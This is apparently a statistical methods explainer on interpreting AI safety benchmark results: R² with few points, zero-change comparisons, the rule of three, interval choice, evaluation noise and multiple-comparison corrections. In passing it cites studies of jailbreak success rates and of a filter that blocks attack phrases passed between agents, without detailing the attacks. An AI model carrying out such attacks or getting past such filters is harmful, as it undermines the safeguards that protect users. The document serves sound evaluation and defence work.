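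Even if a factor has no effect, a line through a few points will usually account for some of their variation. Suppose that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread at every level. By a theorem in The Book of Statistical Proofs, the R² of a straight line through n points then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. For four points, this gives a simple formula:

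probability that R² is at least r = 1 − √r

Noise alone produces an R² of 0.52 or more 28% of the time, 0.17 or more 59% of the time and 0.11 or more 67% of the time. With three independent models, at least one reaches 0.52 about 63% of the time, so noise alone was more likely than not to produce a value like Qwen's somewhere in the study.

The next table shows how quickly this changes with the number of points.

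| Points | Average R² from noise | R² that noise exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With four points, R² has to be above 0.90 before the slope is significant at the 5% level. An R² of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of a trend with four points, but it would be strong evidence with 100.

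These percentages are only approximate for the concurrency study. Very few prompts changed score, so the errors are not close to normal. The score with eight agents also averages eight answers per prompt, which probably makes it less noisy than the score with one agent. Using the same prompts at every level is not a problem in itself, because an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all four averages together and leaves R² unchanged.

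The waiting times in the same study have R² values between 0.95 and 0.99, all above the 0.90 threshold, so their trend is very unlikely to be noise. However, a high R² does not show that the relationship is a straight line. Qwen's R² is 0.948, but its fitted line overstates the wait with four agents by 39%.

### Large effects with a low R²

A low R² can also go with a large effect, especially when the data are individual pass/fail outcomes. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests at one level of a factor and 80% at another, with the same number of prompts at each. The number of harmful answers has doubled. For two groups of equal size, with a difference of d between their rates and an average rate of p̄,

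R² = d² / (4p̄(1 − p̄))

Here d is 0.10 and p̄ is 0.85, so R² is 0.0196. The factor accounts for only about 2% of the variation because most of the variation is between prompts at the same level, where some get a refusal and others don't. If the researchers fit the line to the two averages instead, it goes through both points and R² is 1.

Even very large effects give a modest R² on this kind of data. If a model went from refusing every harmful request to refusing half of them, R² would be 0.33. R² reaches 1 only if the model goes from refusing everything to refusing nothing. A fall from 96% to 93%, which is the 3 pp margin applied to Qwen's AdvBench score, gives an R² of 0.004.

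Gringras provides a real example. The study compared direct calls to six models with three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. The analysis uses eta-squared, which is the equivalent of R² for a factor made up of categories, and its table labels the scaffold's share "Negligible". These are the average safety rates:

- direct calls: 75.9%
- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools: 75.1%
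- multi-agent, in which a second agent criticizes the answer: 75.0%
- map-reduce, which splits the task into parts and combines the results: 68.6%

Map-reduce lowered the safety rate by 7.3 pp, or one extra unsafe response for every 14 queries. That is more than three times the study's margin of 2 pp. It explains so little of the variation partly because the outcomes are pass/fail, and partly because the other three set-ups have nearly the same rate as each other. By a rough calculation from the four averages, differences between set-ups explain 0.44% of the variation, and three quarters of that comes from map-reduce.

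Gringras warns that the low figure "does not mean that scaffolds are safe". For DeepSeek V3.2, the scaffold explained 2.1% of the variation, yet the model's TruthfulQA score differed by as much as 47.5 percentage points between set-ups.

The study's abstract also says that the choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much variation as the choice of scaffold. Shares of variation are based on squared differences, so the typical difference between benchmarks is about six times the typical difference between scaffolds. Much of the benchmark's share reflects how hard the tests are. With direct calls, the models gave the safe answer 83.5% of the time on TruthfulQA but only 33.8% of the time on a test of sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them). Replacing the sycophancy test with an easier one would shrink the benchmark's share without making any scaffold safer.

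### Dropping the lines that fit badly

Researchers who fit many lines sometimes discard those with a low R² as unreliable. This removes the null effects first, because the explained variation is proportional to the square of the slope. If the scatter around the line stays the same, halving the slope cuts the explained variation to a quarter. A slope of exactly zero has an R² near zero however precisely it is measured.

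Liu and colleagues studied how far an agent's values follow those of other agents. They fitted 56 lines and flagged any with an R² below 0.3 as low-quality. In the two models for which they published every R², larger slopes tended to have a higher R² (correlations of 0.64 and 0.70). They reported the average slope for four models both with and without the flagged values.

| Model | Values dropped | Average slope, all 56 values | Average slope after filtering |
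|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 1 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10 | 0.452 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.408 | 0.443 |

The filter raises GPT-3.5-Turbo's average by 18%, because the ten values it drops have an average slope of only about 0.08. It also narrows the gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3-8B by two thirds. The models stay in the same order, and Liu and colleagues sensibly use the unfiltered averages in their main results.

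The five values that the filter dropped for GPT-4o include honesty, self-respect and protecting the environment. Their average slope is about 0.05, so on average GPT-4o barely moved on them when other agents took extreme positions. These are among the most useful results in the study for someone looking for values that stay stable under pressure.

Filtering lines by R² amounts to testing their slopes for significance. Each of these lines has about 11 points, so an R² of 0.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, and a filter that keeps only lines above that R² keeps only slopes that are significant at roughly the 8% level. In the concurrency study, the same filter would have dropped both Llama models and kept Qwen, leaving a single upward trend.

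The concern behind the filter is reasonable, because a low R² can also come from noisy data or a curved relationship. A confidence interval on the slope shows whether a null result is well measured or noisy, and plotting the points will usually reveal a curve.

If the scores don't change at all, R² is undefined, because both the explained and the total variation are zero. In the concurrency study, each of the three models had the same AdvBench refusal rate at every level. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* reports more cases from tests of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. One pair of Qwen models scored 91.3% on BBQ, 57.5% on jailbreak prompts and 49% on TruthfulQA at all five levels. Depending on the software, R² may come out as an error, 0 or 1. In many programming languages, an undefined value fails any comparison with a cut-off,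 so a filter would silently drop the flattest results.

### Testing whether R² is negligible

Researchers can test R² against a margin, as they can a slope. Campbell and Lakens (2019), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, propose a non-inferiority test whose null hypothesis is that the true share of variation is at least some margin Δ. With N observations and K explanatory variables, the first step is to convert R² into an F statistic:

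F = (R²/K) / ((1 − R²)/(N − K − 1))

The p-value is the probability of getting an F value as small as the observed one, or smaller, if the true share were exactly Δ. It comes from a non-central F distribution with a non-centrality parameter of NΔ/(1 − Δ).

Their example is a trial that tested whether 4,580 students in New Zealand would report drinking less if they knew the study was about alcohol. One group was told it was completing a lifestyle survey, and a second was told the survey was about alcohol. A third also answered 20 questions about its drinking before the lifestyle questions. Group membership accounted for 0.0216% of the variation in how much students' drinking changed. With a margin of 1%, the p-value is about one in a billion, and Campbell and Lakens conclude there was no important effect.

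A margin of 1% allows a large effect here. The changes in drinking had a standard deviation of about 24 drinks over four weeks. If one group differed from the other two by five drinks, group membership would account for about 1% of the variation. Five drinks is about as much as the students' average consumption fell over the trial. Measured in drinks, the trial's data support a much stronger claim. The largest gap between groups was 0.85 drinks, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to +2.5.

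The same margin would be far too loose for safety scores. With two levels, it allows a difference of about 4 pp if the average refusal rate is 95%, and 10 pp if it is 50%. The scaffolds' share of 0.5% would easily pass, despite the 7.3 pp loss with map-reduce. To justify 1%, Campbell and Lakens cite the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who described an R² of 0.0196 as "just barely escaping triviality". A drop in the refusal rate from 90% to 80% gives the same R².

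The test is also unsuitable for many safety evaluations. It assumes independent, normally distributed observations, and Campbell and Lakens say that it cannot be used when the same subjects appear in every condition, which excludes paired designs like the concurrency study. It also cannot test how much one factor adds to a model that already includes others, such as the scaffold's contribution once the benchmark is accounted for.

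Running the test on the four averages would not help, because the test is very weak with so few points. With a margin of 10%, the observed R² would have to be below 0.004 to pass, and a factor with no effect would pass only 6% of the time.

Campbell notes that setting the margin in the original units may be easier when a scale is well understood. Safety scores are already in percentage points, so evaluators have little reason to convert a margin into a share of variation.

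## Scores that do not change at all

If no prompt's outcome changes between two conditions, every paired difference is zero, and so is the standard error. The t statistic is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The usual confidence interval and the bootstrap interval both run from zero to zero. These intervals imply perfect precision whether the study used ten prompts or ten thousand, so they can't be measuring uncertainty.

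Banterhearts' *Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6 — Extended Appendices* reports twelve slopes of zero, each with a bootstrap interval of [0.000, 0.000]. They come from a study of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens (words or parts of words) and a large model checks them. The study ran three pairs of models on 420 prompts, with draft lengths of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12 tokens. On each of four safety benchmarks, each pair had the same score at all five lengths.

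These intervals don't prove that no prompt changed. A bootstrap that resamples the five averages instead of the prompts would also give a zero-width interval if equal numbers of prompts had become safe and unsafe. The slopes also compare only one draft length with another. When the study compared speculative with ordinary decoding, two to four of 468 prompts changed outcome for each pair of models. The study used two rules for accepting the small model's drafts, and its tables disagree about all three pairs under one of these rules. One table lists unequal numbers of changes in the two directions for every pair (for the larger Qwen pair, two prompts went from refusal to compliance and none went back), while another gives a change of exactly 0.0 pp on every benchmark. Both tables can be right only if their results were scored differently.

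### Why Qwen failed its equivalence test

In the concurrency study, Qwen's average safety score was identical with one agent and with two. The equivalence test still gave a p-value of 0.5, and Banterhearts reported that the comparison lacked the statistical power to confirm equivalence within 3 percentage points.

Low power can't explain the p-value of 0.5, which requires a test statistic of exactly zero. With an observed difference of zero, both TOST statistics equal 3 pp divided by the standard error. Safety scores lie between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of the paired differences is at most about 1, and the standard error of their mean is at most about 1/√468, or 4.6 pp. Even at that maximum, the statistic would be 0.65 and the p-value 0.26.

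More likely, no prompt changed score, the standard error came out as zero, and the software replaced the undefined statistic with zero. This is an inference, because the prompt-level scores are unpublished, but it fits the published results, in which Qwen's scores on all four safety benchmarks are the same at both levels. Changes that cancelled out would not have caused the failure. If one prompt had become safe and another unsafe, the standard error would have been 0.3 pp and the comparison would have passed the test easily. The only comparison in the study to fail therefore probably failed because none of its scores changed.

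### The rule of three

The remedy is to work with the *discordance rate*, the share of prompts whose outcome differs between two conditions in either direction. If the true rate is d and the prompts are independent, the probability that none of n prompts changes is (1 − d)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact binomial bound for zero changes. When d is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − d is about −d, and that of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in 1983 for medical studies with no adverse events. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

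For Qwen, none of the 468 prompts changed score, so the discordance rate (the share of prompts whose score changes) is below 0.64% with 95% confidence. The average score can't move by more than this share, so the true change lies between −0.64 and +0.64 pp. The same reasoning gives a valid equivalence test. If the true score had fallen by 3 pp, at least 3% of prompts would have to change, and the probability of seeing no changes in 468 prompts would be at most 0.97⁴⁶⁸, or about one in 1.5 million. The p-value should have been about that size instead of 0.5.

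The bound is much looser for a single benchmark. None of Qwen's 100 AdvBench outcomes changed, which rules out a fall of 2.95 pp or more in the refusal rate. Harmful compliance could therefore still have risen from 4% to almost 7%, close to the largest increase the 3 pp margin allows.

If a factor changes nothing, the number of prompts needed to rule out a change as large as the margin grows with the inverse of the margin instead of its inverse square. Ruling out a change of 3 pp takes 99 prompts, 1 pp takes 299 and 0.1 pp takes 2,995. The exact bound also works when a few prompts change: for one, two, three or four changes, the 3 in the rule of three becomes roughly 4.7, 6.3, 7.8 or 9.2. The most changes in any comparison of speculative with ordinary decoding was four in 468 prompts, which puts the discordance rate there below about 1.9%.

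A study of 468 prompts can show no changes even when a factor has a small effect. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar found that processing prompts in batches changed 0.51% of safety labels in one local test. If that were the true rate, and the prompts were independent, a study of this size would show no changes about 9% of the time.

But the bound is a worst case, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using upper bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. An operator who tested ten settings on 468 prompts each, saw no changes, and added up the bounds would plan for a loss of 6.4 pp. The paper recommends using what is already known about the problem, which for Ollama would include the fact that it queues requests.

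### 8,976 pairs from about 300 prompts

The largest Banterhearts comparison in which no score changed tested the KV cache, where a model stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed. This cache can fill most of a GPU's memory in long conversations. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* explains that storing it in FP8, an 8-bit format, instead of the usual 16 bits halves its size. Banterhearts compared the two formats on three sets of harmful prompts, using five small models and six settings that varied the batch size, the temperature and the reuse of cached text. The models refused every prompt in both formats, so the scores matched in all 8,976 pairs.

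The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.033% on the discordance rate, but it assumes the pairs are independent, and these aren't because the study ran the same prompts in every combination of model and setting. In the pilot, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 152*, each set had at most 100 prompts, and the counts in the full study imply the same limit for the harmful sets. With 30 combinations, the 8,976 pairs come from only about 300 different prompts.

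Since none of those 300 prompts changed in any combination, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of similar prompts would change in at least one combination. This bound is still useful, but it is 30 times as large as the one from 8,976 independent pairs.

An earlier Banterhearts study shows how much the choice of prompts matters. It tested the same change of format on three of the same models, but used nearly all of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. Twelve of 1,127 pairs (1.1%) changed, five towards unsafe answers and seven towards safe ones. That rate is about 30 times the naive bound. The models refused 92%, 82% and 99% of the requests, whereas in the larger study they refused every HarmBench prompt. The likely reason is that the larger study used only 100 of the 400 requests, and those happened to be ones that the models always refuse.

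The earlier study also counted its three JailbreakBench comparisons as equivalent at a margin of 1 pp, because their bootstrap intervals had zero width. But each comparison had 100 prompts, so the data could rule out only changes larger than about 3 pp.

Generalizing to other models is even harder. If the five models were a random sample and none of them changed, the upper bound on the share of models that FP8 affects would be 45%. The exact FP8 format matters too. Chimeraforge's synthesis recommends the E4M3 format. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested a different one, E5M2, on Qwen 2.5 7B and reports a "conditional flip" rate of 30.3%, which probably means the share of initially refused requests that the model then answered.

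### Scores at or near 100%

A single score of 0% or 100% has the same problem as a change of zero, because its estimated standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is also zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual interval is unreliable more generally in small evaluations. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

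They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed score. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly. Bowyer and colleagues consider it generally wider than necessary, although the two are very close here:

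| Refusals | Usual 95% interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 of 100 | 92.2% to 99.8% | 90.2% to 98.4% | 90.1% to 98.9% |
| 99 of 100 | 97.0% to 101.0% | 94.6% to 99.8% | 94.6% to 100.0% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

In 1998 Toshiro Tango applied Wilson's idea to differences between paired proportions. For each possible true difference, Tango's method uses the variance the data would have if that difference were correct, so the interval has a nonzero width even when no prompt changes. With zero changes in n prompts, the 90% interval is ±2.71/(n + 2.71), or ±0.57 pp for Qwen. The method is a good default for paired yes/no outcomes, whether or not any of them changed.

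None of these intervals can make up for a test that is too easy. When a model already refuses every prompt, its score can't rise, so the test can't show whether a factor makes the model safer. The score can still fall, so a factor that broke the model's safeguards would have shown up. Banterhearts therefore overstates the problem when it says that these benchmarks leave no headroom for FP8 to move the refusal rate. But the benchmarks could miss a small weakening, because the model may refuse such blatant requests by a wide margin. Prompts that the model only just refuses would be a more sensitive test.

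### When identical answers follow from the set-up

At temperature zero, a model's probabilities can change a lot without changing the answer, as long as the same token stays the most likely. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and the probability of a refusal falls from 95% to 55%. The model would still refuse every time at temperature zero, but at a temperature of 1 its compliance rate would rise from 5% to 45%. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) recommends that safety claims at higher temperatures report how stable the outcome is over several samples, as well as the average. The FP8 study did include temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, but with only one answer per prompt in each condition, and one answer would miss a 5% chance of compliance 95% of the time.

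Temperature zero also makes some comparisons uninformative. Banterhearts ran speculative decoding with two different random seeds, and all 12,018 answers were identical. A seed only affects random sampling, which temperature zero turns off, so this result confirms that the software ran as expected but adds no evidence about safety.

Speculative decoding may be a similar case. Hao and Mou (2026) explain in *CACTUS* that standard speculative sampling forces the output to follow the large model's distribution. At temperature zero, the text should therefore be the same whatever the small draft model proposes, apart from rounding differences. Banterhearts tried a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers, and all 4,006 answers matched those from the normal draft model. Typical acceptance, a looser rule that the study also tested, has no such guarantee, so a null result there is more informative.

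Rounding differences can have large effects. When Banterhearts switched the models from one 16-bit number format to another, between 47% and 64% of the answers changed in some way, and one benchmark score moved by 2.7 pp. In the concurrency study, Qwen's safety scores were the same with one agent and with two, but its MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 63.3%, so at least some of its answers must have changed. Queuing requests should not affect the answers, but Banterhearts never checked whether Ollama gives identical answers under load. The bound of 0.64 pp is therefore still needed for safety.

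## How noise comes to look like a trend

When safety scores change between levels, chance alone can put them in an order that looks like an effect. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that compares the messages passed between AI agents with a list of known attack phrases and blocks close matches. With GPT-5 agents, attacks succeeded in 6.7% of runs with 5 phrases on the list, 10% with 20 and 16.7% with 50, so a longer list seems to make the system less safe.

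Those rates all come from the same 30 questions, so they represent two, three and five successes. Even if only three questions changed outcome between the shortest list and the longest, all in the same direction, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25. The filter also blocked 17 runs at every length. Elsewhere in the study, what appears to be the same 20-phrase set-up gave rates of 6.7% and 16.7%, so the score varied as much between repeats of one setting as it did across the whole trend. On two other models the rate was the same at every length, and Hossain and colleagues sensibly claim no effect.

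### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark score depends partly on which prompts the evaluators happened to choose and on randomness in the model's answers. The scorer's judgment and small numerical differences between runs add more noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from prompts and answers with a standard formula:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt

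The variance is all between prompts if a model always refuses some prompts and never refuses others, and all within prompts if it refuses every prompt half the time. Miller works through a case in between, where the probability of a safe answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Randomness in the answers to each prompt then accounts for two thirds of the variance. Averaging two answers per prompt cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

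Running the same prompts at every level removes much of the noise from differences between prompts, but none of the noise from a model answering the same prompt differently each time. This second source is therefore usually the larger one in paired comparisons, as Wang found by comparing over 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical difference between two models has to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired analysis and 8 in a paired one. Pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. These results come from tests of correct answers, and the balance between the two sources of noise could be different for refusals.

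*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability* (2026) found that resampling the same model produced 10% to 34% of the variance in output on creative tasks. It warns that an evaluator who takes one answer per prompt can mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt or the model.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary by sending 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, an average of 19.4% of prompts received more than one label across the five answers. The average score varies much less, because about 94% of answers had the most common label for their prompt. By a rough calculation, the standard error from this variation is at most 2.4 pp for a refusal rate on 100 prompts, and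 at most 3.4 pp for the difference between two runs of the same prompts. Answers to requests for copyrighted text were far less consistent than answers to requests about self-harm, so the noise also depends on the mix of prompts.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise. In Larsen's study, 7.8% of prompts still received more than one label. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 18%. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many prompts they process together, and a tiny difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found variation between runs at temperature zero, and lists the way servers group requests as one possible cause.

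*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured these rounding effects on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points in a 16-bit number format and almost none in a 32-bit format. The contest has 30 questions, so 9 percentage points corresponds to fewer than three answers.

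Lowering the temperature can also leave the total noise unchanged. In Miller's example, the total variance is 1/4 at a temperature of 1 and still 1/4 at zero, because at zero the model always passes half the prompts and always fails the rest. All of the variance is then between prompts, so sampling more answers per prompt no longer reduces it.

The scorer also adds noise. Larsen's two judge models agreed on 89% of the answers they both labelled, and one of them gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen answers. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a judge's agreement with the reference labels varied by at most 0.6 pp across temperatures, but replacing its detailed instructions with a single sentence lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 pp. The size of this effect, and sometimes its direction, depended on the models involved. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the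 choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, compared with 1.2% for the prompting strategy.

Adding prompts does not reduce this part of the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals that ignore it contain the true score less often as the sample grows. If the true score is 90% and a typical judge is off by 2 pp in either direction, a 95% interval based only on the prompts would contain the true score about 90% of the time with 100 prompts, 60% with 1,000 and 23% with 10,000. A judge's error cancels out when levels are compared if it is the same at every level, but changing the judge partway through a study could create a false trend.

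### Error bars that are too narrow

Error bars are fairly new in this field. When Miller wrote in 2024, researchers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was significant. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, had popularized confidence intervals for its rankings, but they were rare on question-and-answer benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3 report was an exception, though Miller argued that some of its intervals were too narrow because they treated related questions as independent. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error was three times as large once Miller allowed for the shared passages. Wang criticizes some newer benchmarks because their error bars reflect only repeated runs on the same questions, not the choice of questions.

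The usual formula for a confidence interval is also unreliable in small evaluations. It assumes that the average score is roughly normally distributed and that the sample gives a good estimate of the standard error, and both assumptions fail when there are only a few unsafe answers. The 92.5% coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 questions is an average over all true scores from 0 to 100%. Safety scores are often near the top, where coverage is much lower. If a model's true refusal rate is 97%, the usual 95% interval from 100 prompts misses it about 20% of the time. Nearly all of those misses occur when the model refuses 99 or all 100 prompts, which puts the whole interval above 97%.

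Bowyer and colleagues point out that large benchmarks have the same problem once evaluators split them into small subtasks. They recommend a simple Bayesian method for comparing two conditions on separate prompts. The evaluator treats every possible score as equally likely, updates this with the observed passes and failures in each condition, and draws a few thousand pairs of plausible scores. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences within those pairs. They have a separate Bayesian method for paired data, where all the non-Bayesian intervals they tested contained the true difference too rarely in small samples.

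### How often equal levels fall in order

Suppose a factor has no effect, so a model's true safety score is 50% at each of its four levels. If evaluators use a different set of 50 prompts at each level, each score has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the four scores will differ by 2.06 standard errors on average, or about 15 percentage points.

| Prompts per level | Standard error, true score 50% | Average spread of four equal levels, true score 50% | Average spread, true score 90% |
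|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 pp | 14.6 pp | 8.7 pp |
| 100 | 5.0 pp | 10.3 pp | 6.2 pp |
| 468 | 2.3 pp | 4.8 pp | 2.9 pp |
| 1,000 | 1.6 pp | 3.3 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 5,000 | 0.7 pp | 1.5 pp | 0.9 pp |

Four different scores can occur in 24 orders. One order rises at every step and one falls at every step, so chance produces what looks like a trend 1 time in 12. With three levels, as in the phrase-list example, it does so 1 time in 3. With four levels and scores from only 50 pass/fail prompts, ties reduce the chance of a strict rise or fall to about 1 in 20. If a reader also accepts a series with ties, such as 46%, 50%, 50% and 58%, the chance of an apparent trend is about 1 in 8.

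These false trends can be large. The order of the scores doesn't affect how far apart they are, so a series that falls at every step by chance will drop by the same 15 pp on average. Most of these drops would not be statistically significant, because the first and last levels would have to differ by about 20 pp, but someone who only looks at the chart could mistake them for a real effect.

A study of three models on four benchmarks, like the concurrency study, has 12 series. If they are independent and have no ties, the chance that at least one of them falls in strict order is

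1 − (11/12)¹² = 65%

A reader who sees only the chart for that series cannot know that the other 11 went up and down.

### Many tests and flexible choices

The more significance tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. If a factor has no effect, 12 independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and it applies whether one team runs all the tests or 12 teams run one each and only the team with a significant result publishes.

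Noise can look like a trend even if the researchers run a single test, because they might have chosen a different test if the data had looked different. In Larsen's results, the share of prompts that received more than one label across all 20 runs was 24.9% when partial compliance was its own category, 17.8% when it counted as unsafe and 11.4% when it counted as safe. A researcher could defend any of these three rules. But one who tries all of them and reports the one that shows the clearest trend has run three tests, and choices about the judge, the prompts to exclude and the scale of the factor add more. Honest researchers can do this too, since each choice can seem sensible once they have seen the data.

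Sometimes the selection is part of the measurement. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tests a tool that looks for signs of safety training in a model's internal activity. For each of three concepts, the tool runs 16 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts and measures the separation between the two kinds in standard deviations. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5 for every concept. The tool chooses the layer that separates the prompts best, then reports the separation on those same prompts.

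Messenger bootstrapped the 16 pairs and found that 26 of 42 intervals (62%) crossed the pass threshold. For these, a different set of prompts could easily have changed the result. The separation for harmful content in Llama 3.2 3B was 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to the selection and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. But two models without safety training had estimates below their own intervals. Redraws repeat some pairs, which probably makes the prompts easier to separate, so the intervals may be biased as well. New prompts would be a better check than redrawing the old ones.

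### Why the effects that get noticed are exaggerated

In a noisy study, an observed effect has to be large to be statistically significant. Suppose a factor lowers a model's refusal rate from 90% to 88%, and researchers test it with a different set of 100 prompts at each level. The standard error of the difference is 4.4 percentage points (pp), so an observed difference is significant only if it is at least 8.7 pp, more than four times the true effect. About 7% of such studies would find a significant difference. Those differences would average around 10.5 pp in size, and about one in nine would be in the wrong direction, suggesting that the factor made the model safer.

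Andrew Gelman and John Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) calls exaggerating the size of an effect a type M (magnitude) error and getting its direction wrong a type S (sign) error. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes false alarms rarer, but it makes the exaggeration worse because an estimated effect must be larger to be statistically significant.

### The batching study

Kadadekar's study of batching, accepted to an ICML 2026 workshop on hypothesis testing, had an early result that shrank with further checks. The first part tested whether three small models behaved differently at temperature zero when a server processed several prompts together. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and labels on general ability questions in 0.14%, so batching appeared to affect safety more than three times as often as ability. A smaller rerun gave 1.68% and 0.42%, but it was not an independent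 replication because it used an enriched set of prompts.

An automated scorer assigned the labels. After Kadadekar fixed how it handled special characters, 26 changes were towards unsafe answers and 18 towards safe ones. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were artifacts, such as refusals that the model had only reworded. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, close to the original rate for ability questions. Kadadekar was apparently the only reviewer, so this figure is also uncertain, but much of the original gap may have come from the scorer.

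The next part extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels now changed 0.94 times as often as ability labels, so the gap had disappeared. The direction of the safety changes also reversed, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Kadadekar does not conclude that batching makes models safer, and that conclusion would be a mistake, because an automated scorer also produced these labels and nobody checked them by hand.

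The rate of safety label changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across the 15 models. Kadadekar reports no detectable association between this rate and the type of safety training (p = 0.942), but does not claim equivalence. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation is automatic, since a label can't change unless the text does.

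In a third part of the study, Kadadekar varied which other prompts shared the batch and found no overall effect, although the test could reliably detect only changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 labels that changed, 28 became unsafe. That imbalance would be very unlikely by chance if the changes were independent, but they come from three conditions, and the same unstable prompt could have changed in all three. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the intended prompts had run together.

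In the last part, Kadadekar showed that batching does change some answers by rerunning 55 of the cases whose scores had changed in the first part. With the standard software, 22 labels changed again, all of them on safety prompts. With a setting that makes the calculations independent of the batch, no labels or text changed. So the rounding differences are real and can turn a refusal into compliance, but the evidence did not support the claim that they affect safety more than ability.

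### Plans, corrections and new prompts

The simplest protection is to settle the analysis before collecting the data. A useful plan specifies the main score, the levels of the factor, the judge and its instructions, how to count partial answers, and which prompts to exclude. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those results as exploratory.

Researchers who plan many tests can correct for them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 12 tests and a level of 0.05, each p-value has to be below 0.0042. Holm's method applies that limit to the smallest p-value, then divides by 11 for the next smallest, by 10 for the one after, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It limits the chance of any false alarm to the same level as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method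 instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. If the three smallest of 12 p-values are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.011 and the rest are large, only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni and Holm, while all three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

In safety work, strict corrections make real harm easier to miss. With 12 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires about 75% more prompts to keep the same chance of detecting a given effect. Benjamini–Hochberg is often better for a first screening to decide which results to test again.

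That second test should use new prompts. Repeating the same prompts at temperature zero will often reproduce a false trend almost exactly, because the trend came from which prompts happened to be chosen. With new prompts, a series that fell in order by chance has a 1 in 24 chance of doing so again. A single planned test on the new data has a 5% false alarm rate, however many series the researchers looked at the first time. If they report the new estimate whatever the result, it also isn't exaggerated by selecting the most striking series.

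Testing other models can show whether a result holds beyond the system where it was found. Hossain and colleagues retested eight findings from commercial models on two openly available ones, and four held up. The large effects mostly held up, including the filter's success against attacks hidden in tool output. The apparent harm from longer phrase lists did not hold up.

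## Whether the study could have found an effect

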